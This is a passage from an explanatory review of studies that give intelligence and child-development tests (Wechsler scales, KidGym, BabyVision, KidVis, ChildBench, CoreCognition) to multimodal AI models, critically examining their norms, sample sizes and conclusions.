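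A psychologist can read a person's index score as a summary because the subtest scores behind it are usually fairly close. The models' subtest scores often diverged. Gemini Nano, a small text-only model designed to run on phones and similar devices, scored 89 for verbal comprehension, which would be unremarkable in a person. But it was in the top 0.1 percent for general knowledge and the bottom 0.1 percent for explaining how two things are alike. Its 89 averages these two extremes, so it is a poor guide to what the model can do.

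The gaps between indexes were just as unusual. GPT-4o scored 83 points higher on the verbal index than on the perceptual one, and only about 0.2 percent of the norm sample had a gap that large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than the other models on perceptual reasoning because it was average at the balancing puzzles and only somewhat below average at pattern matrices. It still scored near the bottom of the scale at fitting shapes together and spotting what was missing from a picture.

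### Working memory when the prompt stays in view

The working-memory scores are the most impressive in the table, but also the easiest to misread. In the Digit Span subtest, an examiner reads out a string of digits and the person repeats them from memory, either forwards, backwards or in numerical order. A model receives the digits as text, which stays in its prompt while it writes the answer. Most adults would get nearly everything right if they could read the digits from a card, but this would not show that they had exceptional memories.

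Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that access to the whole prompt gave models an advantage, and that the test was given differently from how it was given to the people used to set the norms. They dropped the rule that an arithmetic problem can be repeated only once. They kept instructions such as "Listen", which led some models to reply that they were listening or that they could not hear.

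For a model, the index is closer to a measure of how reliably it can copy and rearrange text than of how much it can hold in mind. Gemini Nano copied text from the prompt easily but had trouble rearranging it. It repeated nine digits forwards but only three backwards, and it failed every item that asked it to sort a mixed string of letters and numbers.

The scale also runs out of difficult items. All ten models could repeat nine digits, the longest string in the forward condition, but so can 17.5 percent of people aged 25 to 29. A model that could repeat a thousand digits would get the same score as one that could repeat only nine.

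### KidGym's five abilities

*Children's Intelligence Tests Pose Challenges for MLLMs?* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, 2026) introduces KidGym, a set of 12 games in which a model controls a character on a grid. The games are based mainly on the Wechsler preschool scale, for children from about two and a half to about seven. The team, which included specialists in child brain science, did not use the original subtests because they may require a child to point to parts of the body, move blocks or draw symbols by hand, and the models being tested can do none of this.

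KidGym measures five abilities, and each differs from the Wechsler index it comes from.

| KidGym ability | Wechsler index behind it | What Ye and colleagues changed |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Processing speed | They score accuracy in following simple instructions, since a model's speed depends largely on its size and hardware |
| Perception reasoning | Visual-spatial, fluid reasoning | They merge two indexes into one ability |
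| Memory | Working memory | The model can look back at earlier pictures, so it only has to find and use the right information |
| Learning | Verbal comprehension | The model has to apply a rule it has just been given |
| Planning | Visual-spatial, processing speed | They add executive function, the conscious control of thought and action, which has no Wechsler index |

Of the abilities KidGym tests, Learning is the least like the Wechsler measure it is based on. The Wechsler verbal comprehension subtests reward children for words and facts they already know. In KidGym's sorting game, the rule may be that faster animals are heavier, and the model has to follow it and ignore what it knows about animals. A child with a large vocabulary might well be good at this too, but the researchers would have to test that.

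Six of KidGym's games target one ability and six combine two. Ye and colleagues accept that no task measures a single ability in isolation, so they try to make the intended ability matter most.

### A maze with one, two and three doors

In KidGym's maze game, for example, which tests planning, the model sees a picture with a character, a diamond, a locked orange door and an orange key. Everything it can interact with has a number. The program lists the possible actions in random order, and the model answers with the letter of the action it chooses. At the first step it can go for the diamond or pick up the key. If it picks up the key, it can then unlock the door and take the diamond.

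Two features of the display compensate for weaknesses in the models. A strip at the bottom, called the backpack, shows what the character is carrying, because models sometimes failed to keep track of a key they had already picked up. A hint bar on the left shows any rule or target the model needs. The model also selects high-level actions, such as "obtain item with label 2", and the character moves there automatically. As a result, the maze mainly tests planning and requires little memory or control of movement.

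The second level has two doors and the third has three. Each extra door adds a key to fetch and a lock to open, so the shortest solution grows from three actions to about five and then seven. The table shows the proportion of mazes solved by the shortest route.

| Doors | OpenAI's o3 | GPT-5 | People | Random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
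| 3 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.97 | 0.12 |

GPT-5 solved 97 percent of the one-door mazes but only 11 percent of the hardest mazes, which have three doors. That is no better than choosing at random. If the three doors were just three separate chances to make the same mistake, it would have solved about 0.97³, or 91 percent. The extra doors must therefore add a difficulty that the one-door maze does not have, perhaps working out which key to fetch first.

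The prompt also affects the scores. In these runs, the model had to reply with only a letter. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning first, o3's success rate with three doors rose from 0.27 to 0.73. Ye and colleagues write that this kind of prompt made no substantial difference to o3, which is true of most of the games but clearly not of this one. A low planning score may therefore partly reflect a prompt that didn't let the model write out a plan.

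KidGym also places objects at random and varies the setting, which might be a farm or a supermarket. Ye's team ran 100 random rounds of each game at each level, 3,600 in all, and used the same rounds for every model. The easiest level of one game has more than 100 trillion possible starting positions, so a model is very unlikely to have seen a particular question during training. This is an advantage over the Wechsler scales and M3GIA, which have fixed questions.

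Randomisation protects less well against practice on the same kind of puzzle. KidGym's code has been public since September 2025, according to the project's web page (ShanghaiTech University AIDA Lab, *KidGym*, 2025). A developer could use it to generate unlimited practice mazes, and a model trained on them might do well without planning any better elsewhere.

### What the models found hard

The nine models in the main test did worst at a puzzle that involved choosing which of four pieces completed an abstract pattern of blocks. At the easiest level, people scored 1.00 and the best model, GPT-5, scored 0.30. Guessing would score 0.25 on average, and with 100 rounds, a difference of that size could easily be luck.

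o3 scored 0.83 on a similar game that uses pictures of animals instead of blocks. Ye and colleagues conclude that models struggle with images they cannot easily put into words. That may be right, but the animal pictures also contain other clues. In their example, the model has to restore a pink pig, and only the correct piece matches the pig's colour, so a model could choose it without paying much attention to shape.

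In the counting game, the model has to collect an exact number of items, some of which lie in piles of two or three. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best model score at the easiest level, 0.72, while people again scored 1.00. Models often counted a pile as one item. GPT-4o never succeeded, although random choices would have succeeded about 15 percent of the time, so it must have made the same mistake consistently.

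Models miscount partly because they don't see the pictures clearly. When Ye and colleagues repeated the easiest level at a higher resolution, with each grid square 96 pixels across instead of 64, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 0.54 to 0.79 and o3's from 0.30 to 0.59. They point out that people have no trouble at 64 pixels, and argue that models lack a robust sense of quantity. But if a child counted correctly only when the pictures were enlarged, a psychologist would want an eye test before concluding anything about the child's arithmetic. The models' counting scores seem to reflect both weak perception and a weak sense of quantity, in proportions that differ from model to model.

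The researchers also report that models do much worse when a game combines two abilities, but their results only partly support this. In the memory version of the maze, the diamond disappears after the first picture and the model has to open the right treasure chest. GPT-5's success rate at the easiest level fell from 0.97 to 0.62, but the chests also make the game harder to win by luck, and random success fell from 0.38 to 0.05. In another version, the model has to learn which colour of key opens which door, and GPT-5 still scored 0.95.

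Adding memory to the animal puzzle made almost no difference to the best models' scores. GPT-5 scored 0.74 with the target in view and 0.77 with it hidden. This makes sense because in the memory games the program sends the model all the earlier pictures along with the current one, and the target is hidden only in the current one.

This affects how we should read the ability scores. For each game, Ye and colleagues calculate

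w = 0.2p₁ + 0.3p₂ + 0.5p₃

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the success rates at the three levels. They then average w over all the games that involve an ability and multiply by 100. GPT-5 gets 67 for memory, which looks mediocre. In two of the four memory games its w is 0.995 or higher. The other two are the memory maze, at 0.16, and the animal puzzle, at 0.54, and GPT-5 also struggles with the versions of those that need no memory. Its memory score is low mainly because of planning and vision. (The published table also gives GPT-5 98 for learning, but the formula gives 84 when applied to its results.)

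### Adults instead of children

Ye and colleagues describe KidGym as "mirroring the stages of children's cognitive growth". No children took part in the study. The human testers were university students aged 20 to 25, with at least 30 for each game and level. They found the games easy, scored at least 0.92 on all of them and attributed some of their errors to misclicks.

These scores show that people can solve the games and that the pictures are clear enough for them. They can't serve as a norm, because a norm depends on differences between people and nearly everyone got nearly everything right. They also provide no information about development. The three levels differ in the number of doors, items or rules, and nobody has shown that any level corresponds to an age. We don't know, for example, whether a typical four-year-old could solve the two-door maze. The benchmark therefore can't support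 a claim that a model plans like a child of a certain age.

Researchers who adapt psychological tests for models often use small human samples. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), for example, compares models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 with samples of 9 to 11 people on pattern matrices, spatial working memory and card sorting.

It is also unclear whether KidGym measures the abilities in its table. The child specialists' advice is some reason to think it does, since they know what the Wechsler subtests demand. But the decades of evidence supporting the Wechsler scales do not automatically apply to a new game based on them. Researchers could test KidGym directly by having several hundred children aged three to seven take both it and the Wechsler scale. If the planning and learning scores correlated with the Wechsler indexes they came from, the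 labels would be better supported, and the same children could supply norms. KidGym would suit such a study because it is already a simple game that people can play online.

For now, KidGym is better for finding out where models fail, because researchers can change one feature of a game at a time, as they did with picture sharpness. Only the original Wechsler scale has real norms, but those come from people who heard the digits once and had to remember them.

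### New items with old norms

In *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built ten web-based subtests modelled on the fourth edition of the Wechsler children's scale. They wrote new items because the originals are protected. A model takes the subtests by operating a browser. The researchers tried to keep the original norms by converting the model's raw scores with the age tables for children.

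That conversion works only if the new items are as hard for children at each age as the old ones. Child psychologists reviewed the tasks, but only children's answers can show how hard the items are, as with a translated test.

The results show that the norm tables fit models badly. To test whether models could imitate children, Shen's team told each model to act a certain age. GPT-5.4, told to act seven, got every working-memory item right and scored 5.33 standard deviations above the mean, equivalent to an index score of 180. If scores followed the normal curve that far, about one child in 20 million would do as well, and no norm sample is nearly large enough to support such a figure. On a web version of Block Design, the same model earned 9 percent of the available points.

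GPT-5.4's full-scale IQ was 131, which combines index scores of 180 for both verbal ability and working memory, 70 for visual reasoning and 79 for processing speed. When Shen and colleagues told the model to be sixteen, it earned almost the same share of the total points (52 percent instead of 53), but its IQ fell to 103, largely because the norms for older children are higher. A model has no age, so any choice of norm table is arbitrary, including the one Galatzer-Levy's team used, which is for people aged 25 to 29.

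The web version puts the memory items and the questions on different pages, but the models still scored at or near the maximum. Another condition restricted what the model could carry over from page to page, among other constraints meant to make it behave like a young child. In that condition, Gemini 3.1 Pro's digit-span score fell from 1.00 to 0.47, while GPT-5.4's did not change. A model's "memory" in such a test depends partly on what the surrounding software lets it reread.

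### Newer models

The best evidence on progress comes from Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*. They wrote their own version of the adult scale, with nine subtests and 428 new items, because the original was too easy for models in some areas and too hard in others. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of Google's Gemini models, from oldest to newest.

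| Subtest | 1.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro | 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing patterns | 28.9 | 62.2 | 80.0 |
| Balancing scales, shown in pictures | 30.8 | 69.2 | 97.4 |
| Balancing scales, described in words | 46.2 | 89.7 | 97.4 |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 53.1 | 63.3 | 79.6 |
| Reversing a string of digits | 38.9 | 88.9 | 100.0 |

The two balancing subtests use the same equations, so the difference between their scores measures how much worse a model does when it has to read them from a picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 20 percentage points lower with pictures, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored no lower. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues interpret the slower progress on visual tasks as a sign that the models' design limits them in ways more data and computing power may not overcome. Their newest results make this explanation hard to defend for the balancing puzzles, although models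 still fall short on patterns and missing details.

The working-memory items now include strings of up to 1,600 digits, far more than a person could hold in working memory. However, the string stays in the prompt, and in one subtest the model only has to say which of four options matches it, which a person with a printout and enough time could also do.

The researchers compare models with earlier models instead of with people, so these percentages can't be converted into human percentiles. They also did not repeat the original Wechsler subtests with the newer models, so the 2024 result that models are in the bottom 1 percent for perceptual reasoning applies to systems that are now several generations old. KidGym's scores are also becoming outdated. Its project page still lists only the nine original models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Gemini 3.1 Pro beats on every visual subtest in the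 table.

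## BabyVision and other visual tests that compare models with young children

The KidGym study included no children, but Chen and colleagues, who released BabyVision in January 2026, did test them. They report that the best model scored 20 points below six-year-olds and that most leading models were well behind three-year-olds. However, the children took only 20 puzzles, and only models and adults attempted all 388 in the full benchmark.

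Chen's team wanted puzzles that depend on seeing and as little as possible on language or knowledge. Models already did well on tests that combine pictures with expert knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had scored 92.8 percent on MMMU, a set of university-level questions. But scores like this can come partly from the text. In an earlier study that Chen's team cites, a model scored 42.9 percent on MMMU without seeing the pictures.

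### Choosing the puzzles

BabyVision has 22 types of puzzle in four categories, based on textbooks for children under 12 and standardised tests of visual development. The solver must tell very similar shapes apart in discrimination puzzles, follow lines and paths in tracking puzzles, picture solid objects in spatial puzzles, and find the rule behind a set of figures in pattern puzzles.

For each type, the researchers picked four or five example pictures, about 100 in all. They searched the web for similar pictures and collected roughly 4,000, leaving out any that contained a lot of text or required cultural knowledge. Annotators wrote a question, an answer and a worked solution for each usable picture. Two experts then checked every question independently, and the team kept it only if both agreed on the answer and the reasoning. About one picture in ten remained after these steps.

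This process removes ambiguous questions, but Chen and colleagues did not calibrate the puzzles on a large sample of children. The researchers devised the four categories themselves, and we don't know whether these correspond to four separate abilities.

### Three pieces of rubbish and three bins

In one tracking puzzle, tangled lines connect a plastic cup to a blue bin, an old newspaper to a yellow bin and an apple core to a green bin. A person can solve the puzzle by tracing each line with a finger.

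Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model in the study, described the cup's line as going left, curving down around the outside of the tangle, running along the bottom and rising to the green bin. It described the apple core's line as going left along the top and then down the second vertical line to the blue bin. The model had swapped the cup and the apple core, apparently by switching from one line to another at a crossing. It matched the newspaper to the correct bin, the yellow one, only because that bin was left over.

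Chen and colleagues attribute such mistakes to a "verbalisation bottleneck". In their view, the model turns the picture into something like words before it reasons, and loses whatever words can't capture. "Goes left and curves down" could describe several lines in a tangle, so a model that relies on this description can't tell which line it was following. They explain an error on a missing-piece puzzle the same way. The model described one option as having a "shoulder" and another as having a narrow "neck", and chose the wrong shape.

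The explanation is plausible, but much of the evidence for it is the model's written reasoning, which may not match how it reached the answer. *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), another visual benchmark from the same month, suggests that models lose the line earlier, when they cut the picture into small patches. Low resolution could also be to blame, as it partly was in KidGym's counting game. Researchers could test this by redrawing the same tangle at several sizes. If a model lost the line only in the small versions, its problem would be with seeing rather than with words.

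Chen's team used reinforcement learning to train a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 1,400 similar puzzles, rewarding it for right answers. Its overall score rose from 13.1 to 17.9 percent, but its tracking score fell from 10.8 to 9.6 percent, a difference of about one question. The researchers argue that this kind of training mainly improves written reasoning, which is little use for following a line. The result is some indirect evidence for the bottleneck, but it could also mean that the model never saw the lines clearly.

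### Scores on the full set

Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, took the full benchmark. Each model took it three times, at its highest reasoning setting where the setting was adjustable. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Category | Example | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Matching a figure to its shadow | 92.3 | 53.7 | 27.3 |
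| Tracking | Finding the way through a maze | 94.6 | 43.4 | 34.9 |
| Spatial perception | Counting stacked blocks | 94.7 | 46.2 | 35.2 |
| Pattern recognition | Continuing a series of rotations | 97.8 | 53.9 | 54.9 |
| All puzzles | | 94.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 |

(The published table has Gemini's scores for discrimination and spatial perception the other way round, but the scores for the individual puzzle types add up to the figures given here.)

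With 388 puzzles, a score near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so the 44-point gap between Gemini and the adults is far too large to be luck. Some other models did much worse than Gemini, including Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 14.2 percent despite answering the text-only PISA questions almost perfectly in several languages.

Block counting, in which the solver counts the cubes in a stack, including those hidden behind or beneath others, produced one of the widest gaps. Adults scored 100 percent and the best model scored 20.5 percent. If the adult score is an average, none of the 16 adults made a mistake on any block puzzle, which is surprising for such a fiddly task. Adults also scored 100 percent on eight other task types. Chen and colleagues do not explain how they combined the adults' answers, so the adult baseline may be slightly too high, but not by nearly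 enough to account for the gap.

### Drawing the answer

If putting the picture into words is the obstacle, a model that can answer by drawing should do better. To test this, Chen and colleagues adapted 280 of the puzzles into BabyVision-Gen. An image generator has to mark the answer on the original picture, for example by circling the odd one out or tracing a route, without changing anything else. Another AI model then compares the marked picture with a reference drawing.

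The best of the three generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro, solved 18.3 percent of the puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 solved 9.8 percent and Qwen-Image-Edit 4.8 percent. None of them solved any of the maze or tangled-line puzzles, although drawing should help most with these.

Chen and colleagues warn against comparing these scores directly with those on the main test. The generators are different models, and drawing is a demanding way to answer. A maze counts as solved only if the line follows the same route as the reference, so a generator could identify the right route but fail by drawing it badly. The results don't refute the bottleneck, but they suggest that letting a model answer without words is not enough. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that generators also need robust visual understanding.

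To check the automatic marking, people with doctoral-level training marked 280 of Nano Banana Pro's drawings. They agreed with the AI marker on 269, but they accepted 75 as correct. That rate of 26.8 percent is well above the 18.3 percent in the main results, and the difference is unexplained. No people took the drawing version, so it has no human baseline.

### Twenty puzzles at one school

For the comparison with children, the team gave 20 puzzles selected from across the benchmark to 80 pupils at one school, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. Each age group had one 45-minute class period.

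Each of the 20 puzzles is worth 5 points out of 100, so a 20-point gap is a difference of four puzzles. How much that gap matters depends on whether we care about these particular puzzles or about visual ability in general.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the model solves 10 of the puzzles and the six-year-olds solve 14 on average. For each puzzle, we can take the share of children who solved it and subtract the model's score, which is 1 or 0. The 20 differences average 0.20. If their standard deviation is 0.5, which is realistic when the model's score is always 1 or 0, the standard error (the typical distance between a sample's average and the true one) is

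0.5 / √20 = 0.11

The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap then runs from about −3 to 43 points. On another set of 20 similar puzzles, the model might do about as well as the children or far worse. Choosing puzzles from different categories narrows this range somewhat, but 20 puzzles can't cover all 22 types.

The choice of children adds less uncertainty. If six-year-olds' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of 20 children has a standard error of 15/√20, or 3.4 points, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points either way. So the children were probably better than the model at these particular puzzles, but the evidence that they were better at visual puzzles in general is much weaker.

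The margin of 7 points is also valid only if the children are a random sample of six-year-olds. Pupils at one school share teachers and often come from similar families, so testing more of them would not make the sample more representative. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that results may vary with education and culture. Education matters here because they took their puzzle types partly from children's textbooks, and a school that uses such books gives its pupils practice at this kind of puzzle.

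The testing conditions may matter even more for three-year-olds. The questions in the full benchmark average 26 words, and most have no answer options. Three-year-olds can't read the questions or write down answers, so an adult must have helped, but Chen and colleagues do not describe how. A three-year-old may also lose interest long before the end of a 45-minute session. The three-year-olds' scores could therefore underestimate what they can see, which would make the models look better by comparison.

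The study's results make it hard to believe the abstract's claim that the puzzles are basic tasks that even three-year-olds "can solve effortlessly". Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored above the three-year-olds, but it got only half of the full benchmark right. If it did about as well on the 20 puzzles, the three-year-olds failed more than half of them.

### Do the puzzles test pre-linguistic skills?

Chen and colleagues cite research on infants to support their argument that models lack "pre-language" visual skills. Within months of birth, babies can tell shapes apart and follow moving objects, and some psychologists argue that people are born with basic systems for representing objects and space. But a baby keeping track of a toy behind a screen is doing something very different from a pupil working out how a cube unfolds.

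The adults' scores support this distinction. Adults with degrees solved 77.8 percent of the cube-unfolding puzzles and 80 percent of those that involved finding identical figures. If these skills were complete before children learned to talk, educated adults should not fail a fifth or more of the time. Adults scored 91.7 percent on the metro-map puzzles, which involve finding the shortest route between two stations. These puzzles use no difficult language, but the solver has to know what a station is and compare possible routes. In another type, the solver has to supply missing letters and numbers, which children have to learn.

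"Pre-linguistic" could mean that people acquire a skill before language, or only that they can use it without words. Many BabyVision puzzles fit the second meaning, since someone can, for example, picture a folded cube without naming its faces. That is enough to support the argument about the verbalisation bottleneck, but not the claim that models lack something babies have.

The claim is more convincing for some puzzles than for others. Following a line through a crossing is a simple visual act. On one type of puzzle that requires it, adults scored 100 percent and Gemini 83.3 percent, while several other models scored zero. On a similar type, connecting objects by their lines, Gemini scored 13.2 percent. A general inability to follow lines would not explain the gap between Gemini's two scores, so the details of the puzzle must matter a great deal.

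### Baselines of three children and two

Young children scored far higher than models on two other benchmarks. KidVis, by Wang and colleagues, tests six abilities through ten tasks with 50 multiple-choice questions each. The abilities come from John Carroll's work on human abilities and from two standardised tests of children's visual perception. Three children aged 6 to 7 averaged 95.3 out of 100, while GPT-5, the best of 20 models, scored 67.3. GPT-5 did worst on tracking, where it scored 48.0 and the children scored 95.8.

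On some KidVis tasks, models make mistakes by relying on what is typical instead of what the picture shows. When a picture showed a cat with five legs, models often answered that it had four. Other tasks test skills that children have to be taught, such as reading a clock, which many are still learning at six. These three children's near-perfect scores on a test that includes clock faces suggest that they may have been ahead of their age group, or at least well taught.

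*Easy for Children, Hard for AI* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ChildBench, which has 5,346 questions on spatial and visual reasoning, discrimination, counting and tracking. Its human baseline of 96 percent comes from two "5-year-old children", accompanied by their parents, who answered 100 randomly chosen questions. Liu and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if both children got it right. This rule is strict, since it means each child scored at least 96 percent. But the parents could easily have helped, even just by asking whether a child was sure.

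| Benchmark | Children | Questions | Children's score | Best model in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision | 20 at each of ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, one school | 20 | About 20 points above the best model at age 6 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
| KidVis | 3, aged 6 to 7 | 500 | 95.3 | GPT-5 (67.3) |
| ChildBench | 2, aged 5, with parents | 100 | 96.0 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training (52.0) |

If two five-year-olds can answer nearly all of 100 questions, a model that fails half of them lacks some ability those children have. But samples this small can't show how well five-year-olds do in general. Suppose one six-year-old in five would score no higher than GPT-5 on KidVis. A random sample of three six-year-olds would include none of these low scorers 51 percent of the time (0.8³).

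Young children's scores also differ widely across the three benchmarks. If Gemini scored about 50 percent on BabyVision's 20 puzzles, the six-year-olds who took them scored about 70 percent, well below the five-year-olds on ChildBench. The benchmarks used different puzzles and tested different children. Nobody can say how much each difference contributes to the gap, because no group of children has taken more than one of the tests.

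The model scores on ChildBench are only roughly comparable with each other and with the children's. The 52 percent is the score of a small model that Liu and colleagues trained on other questions from the benchmark. It scored 32.9 percent before training. Most of the pictures come from 86 templates, which the researchers filled with different animals, fruits and other items, so the model had probably practised on layouts that came up again in the test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44.6 percent without such training. It answered a random sample of 500 questions, while the trained model answered a separate set of 1,069.

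Wang and colleagues also conclude from KidVis that larger models do not see better, which they call a "Scaling Law Paradox", but their data can't support this. Their example is the Qwen3-VL family, which scored 34.3 with 4 billion parameters, 38.6 with 8 billion and 36.3 with 30 billion. On 500 questions, the 2.3-point gap between the 8-billion and 30-billion models could easily be chance. On BabyVision, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 22.2 percent and the 8-billion version 13.1, so size does seem to help somewhat.

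### BabyVision scores in late 2026

Models improved quickly on BabyVision after January. The best open model listed on the leaderboard site LLM Stats by June 2026 was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 68.5 percent. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists 85.7 percent for that model's successor, Kimi K3, and between 81.2 and 90.5 percent for four rival models. The highest of these scores is 3.6 points below the adults' 94.1 percent.

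All five models could write and run Python code during the test. A program can crop and enlarge part of a picture, or follow a line by checking the colour of one pixel after another. This is a legitimate way to solve a puzzle, but it is not how a child tracks a line. A high score might therefore reflect programming skill as much as visual ability.

For some other visual benchmarks, the results page lists two scores for Kimi K3, which give a rough idea of how much the code might help. NVIDIA, which also publishes results for the model, labels such a pair as scores without and with tools. The difference is about 2 points on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, and 18 points on ZeroBench. Even if code added 18 points on BabyVision, Kimi K3 would score about 68 percent without it, still well above January's best of 49.7 percent.

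Nobody has published new scores for children alongside these results. But the six-year-olds scored about 20 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro Preview on their 20 puzzles, and the newer models score 31 to 41 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro Preview on the benchmark. If that improvement carries over to the 20 puzzles, all five models would now beat the six-year-olds, at least when using Python. The January finding about six-year-olds therefore applies to models from late 2025 and may not hold for newer ones.

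The improvement also weakens Chen and colleagues' prediction that progress would probably require changes to how models are designed. Developers don't disclose enough for outsiders to know what changed, and a new design may be part of it. But neither access to Python nor practice on similar questions changes a model's design. The BabyVision questions have been public since January, along with a description of how to train on similar ones. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, this kind of training raised the small model's score on one type of puzzle, completing flat patterns, from 23.3 to 45.0 percent. As with KidGym's mazes, such practice might not help the model much on other tasks.

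### Easy questions that models still get wrong

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 544 simple questions, some with pictures and some without. Google released it in November 2026. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

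The questions in Humanity's First Exam come in 136 families of four (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Each family has one original question and three variations that change details such as the wording or the objects. A model gets credit for consistency only if it answers the whole family correctly across repeated runs.

On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly. When Kelly and colleagues required consistency, the average for these five fell to 85.8 percent, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 percent. Weaker models fell much further, and the lowest consistency score the researchers chart is 18.6 percent.

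A small error rate is enough to cause such a large fall. If a model gets each question right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four in a row right about 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴). The stricter score is still useful, because someone who relies on a model for hundreds of small tasks needs to know how often something will go wrong. But a low score does not show that the model lacks the underlying skill, since the five best models could solve every family when given four tries.

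Vision remains the weak point. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with questions about text and symbols. This fits Chen and colleagues' view that more written reasoning does little to help a model that has misread a picture. But their stronger claim, that leading models lack basic visual skills, no longer describes the best models well, because those models misread pictures only occasionally on questions like these.

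Other mistakes persist across repeated attempts. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) presents examples from a benchmark about what people infer from a scene without thinking. One question is whether two more white books would fit on a library shelf. The shelf has gaps wide enough for both, but Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash all got the question wrong in three tries out of three.

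Elorian, an AI company, chose this example because the models failed. Kelly and colleagues likewise kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if people would find it easy and the mistake absurd. This method is good for finding weaknesses, but it guarantees that people will look better than the models used to select the questions, so the results can't show how models compare with people on everyday visual tasks.

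## CoreCognition and KiVA: whether models gain abilities in the order children do

To say that a model has reached the level of a six-year-old is to place it on a developmental scale, which assumes that children gain abilities in a rough order. If nearly all children can find a hidden toy before they can work out how a set of gears turns, a child who can't find the toy will almost certainly fail with the gears too. A psychologist can therefore use a child's place on the scale to help predict how the child would do on untried tasks.

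On a perfect scale, no child passes the late gear task but fails the early toy task. Real children sometimes do this through luck or inattention, but if it is common, failing the early task no longer predicts failing the late one. The scale is therefore useful for models only if they rarely pass late tasks while failing early ones.

### Piaget's stages and Spelke's core knowledge

The best-known order comes from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who divided childhood into four stages. In the sensorimotor stage, from birth to about two, infants learn by sensing things and acting on them. In the preoperational stage, from two to seven, they gradually master symbols such as words. At about seven they enter the concrete operational stage and can mentally reverse a physical change, for example by imagining poured water going back into its glass. In the formal operational stage, which begins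 at 11 or 12, they extend this reasoning to abstract and hypothetical cases.

Piaget saw object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when nobody can see them, as the main achievement of the first stage. According to *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), he thought infants develop it gradually through action. In one classic test, an infant finds a toy under one cup several times, then watches an adult move the toy to a second cup. Younger infants often keep searching under the first.

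The American psychologist Elizabeth Spelke proposed a different theory, called core knowledge. It holds that specialised systems for representing things such as objects, numbers and other people work from very early in life, and that later learning builds on them. Much of the evidence comes from experiments that measure how long babies look at an event. Babies tend to look longer at an event that would be impossible if a hidden object still existed than at a possible one. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments of this kind that found object permanence at three and a half months.

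Both theories put object permanence near the start and treat later reasoning as dependent on it, but psychologists dispute whether children develop in strict stages. The same baby can seem to have object permanence in a test that requires looking but not in one that requires reaching. Children also usually understand that spreading out a row of coins doesn't change how many there are before they understand that pouring water doesn't change its volume, although Piaget put both in the same stage. Abilities may still develop in a rough order, but the age at which one appears depends on the task.

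### Twelve abilities in CoreCognition

Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, tested whether models gain abilities in the order children do. Their benchmark, CoreCognition, has 1,503 questions about pictures and videos and covers 12 abilities, with at least 95 questions on each. The researchers took the idea of core knowledge from Spelke's tradition and the order from Piaget. They left out Piaget's preoperational stage, which they regard as a transition.

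They tested 230 models with 11 different prompts and rotated the order of the answer options. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for people and two models, OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QVQ-72B.

| Stage | Ability | People | o1 | QVQ-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | Boundary: where one object ends and another begins | 86 | 79 | 83 |
| Sensorimotor | Continuity: a train partly inside a tunnel is one object | 79 | 64 | 65 |
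| Sensorimotor | Permanence: hidden objects still exist | 88 | 57 | 53 |
| Sensorimotor | Spatiality: where objects are in relation to each other | 76 | 61 | 70 |
| Sensorimotor | Perceptual constancy: a ball keeps its size as it moves away | 91 | 88 | 80 |
| Concrete operational | Intuitive physics: how objects fall and move | 92 | 75 | 59 |
| Concrete operational | Perspective-taking: what someone else sees | 92 | 55 | 83 |
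| Concrete operational | Conservation: poured water keeps its volume | 89 | 78 | 81 |
| Concrete operational | Hierarchical relations: all roses are flowers, but not the reverse | 72 | 75 | 45 |
| Formal operational | Intentions: what someone is trying to do | 82 | 88 | 31 |
| Formal operational | Mechanical reasoning: how a mechanism will behave | 88 | 85 | 50 |
| Formal operational | Tool use: which object will serve a purpose | 92 | 98 | 95 |

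o1 had the highest overall score of any model in the published table. It averaged 70 percent on the sensorimotor abilities and 90 percent on the formal operational ones, while people averaged 84 and 87. It was almost perfect at tool use but got only 57 percent of the permanence questions right. Li and colleagues found the same general pattern across their models and call it a core knowledge deficit.

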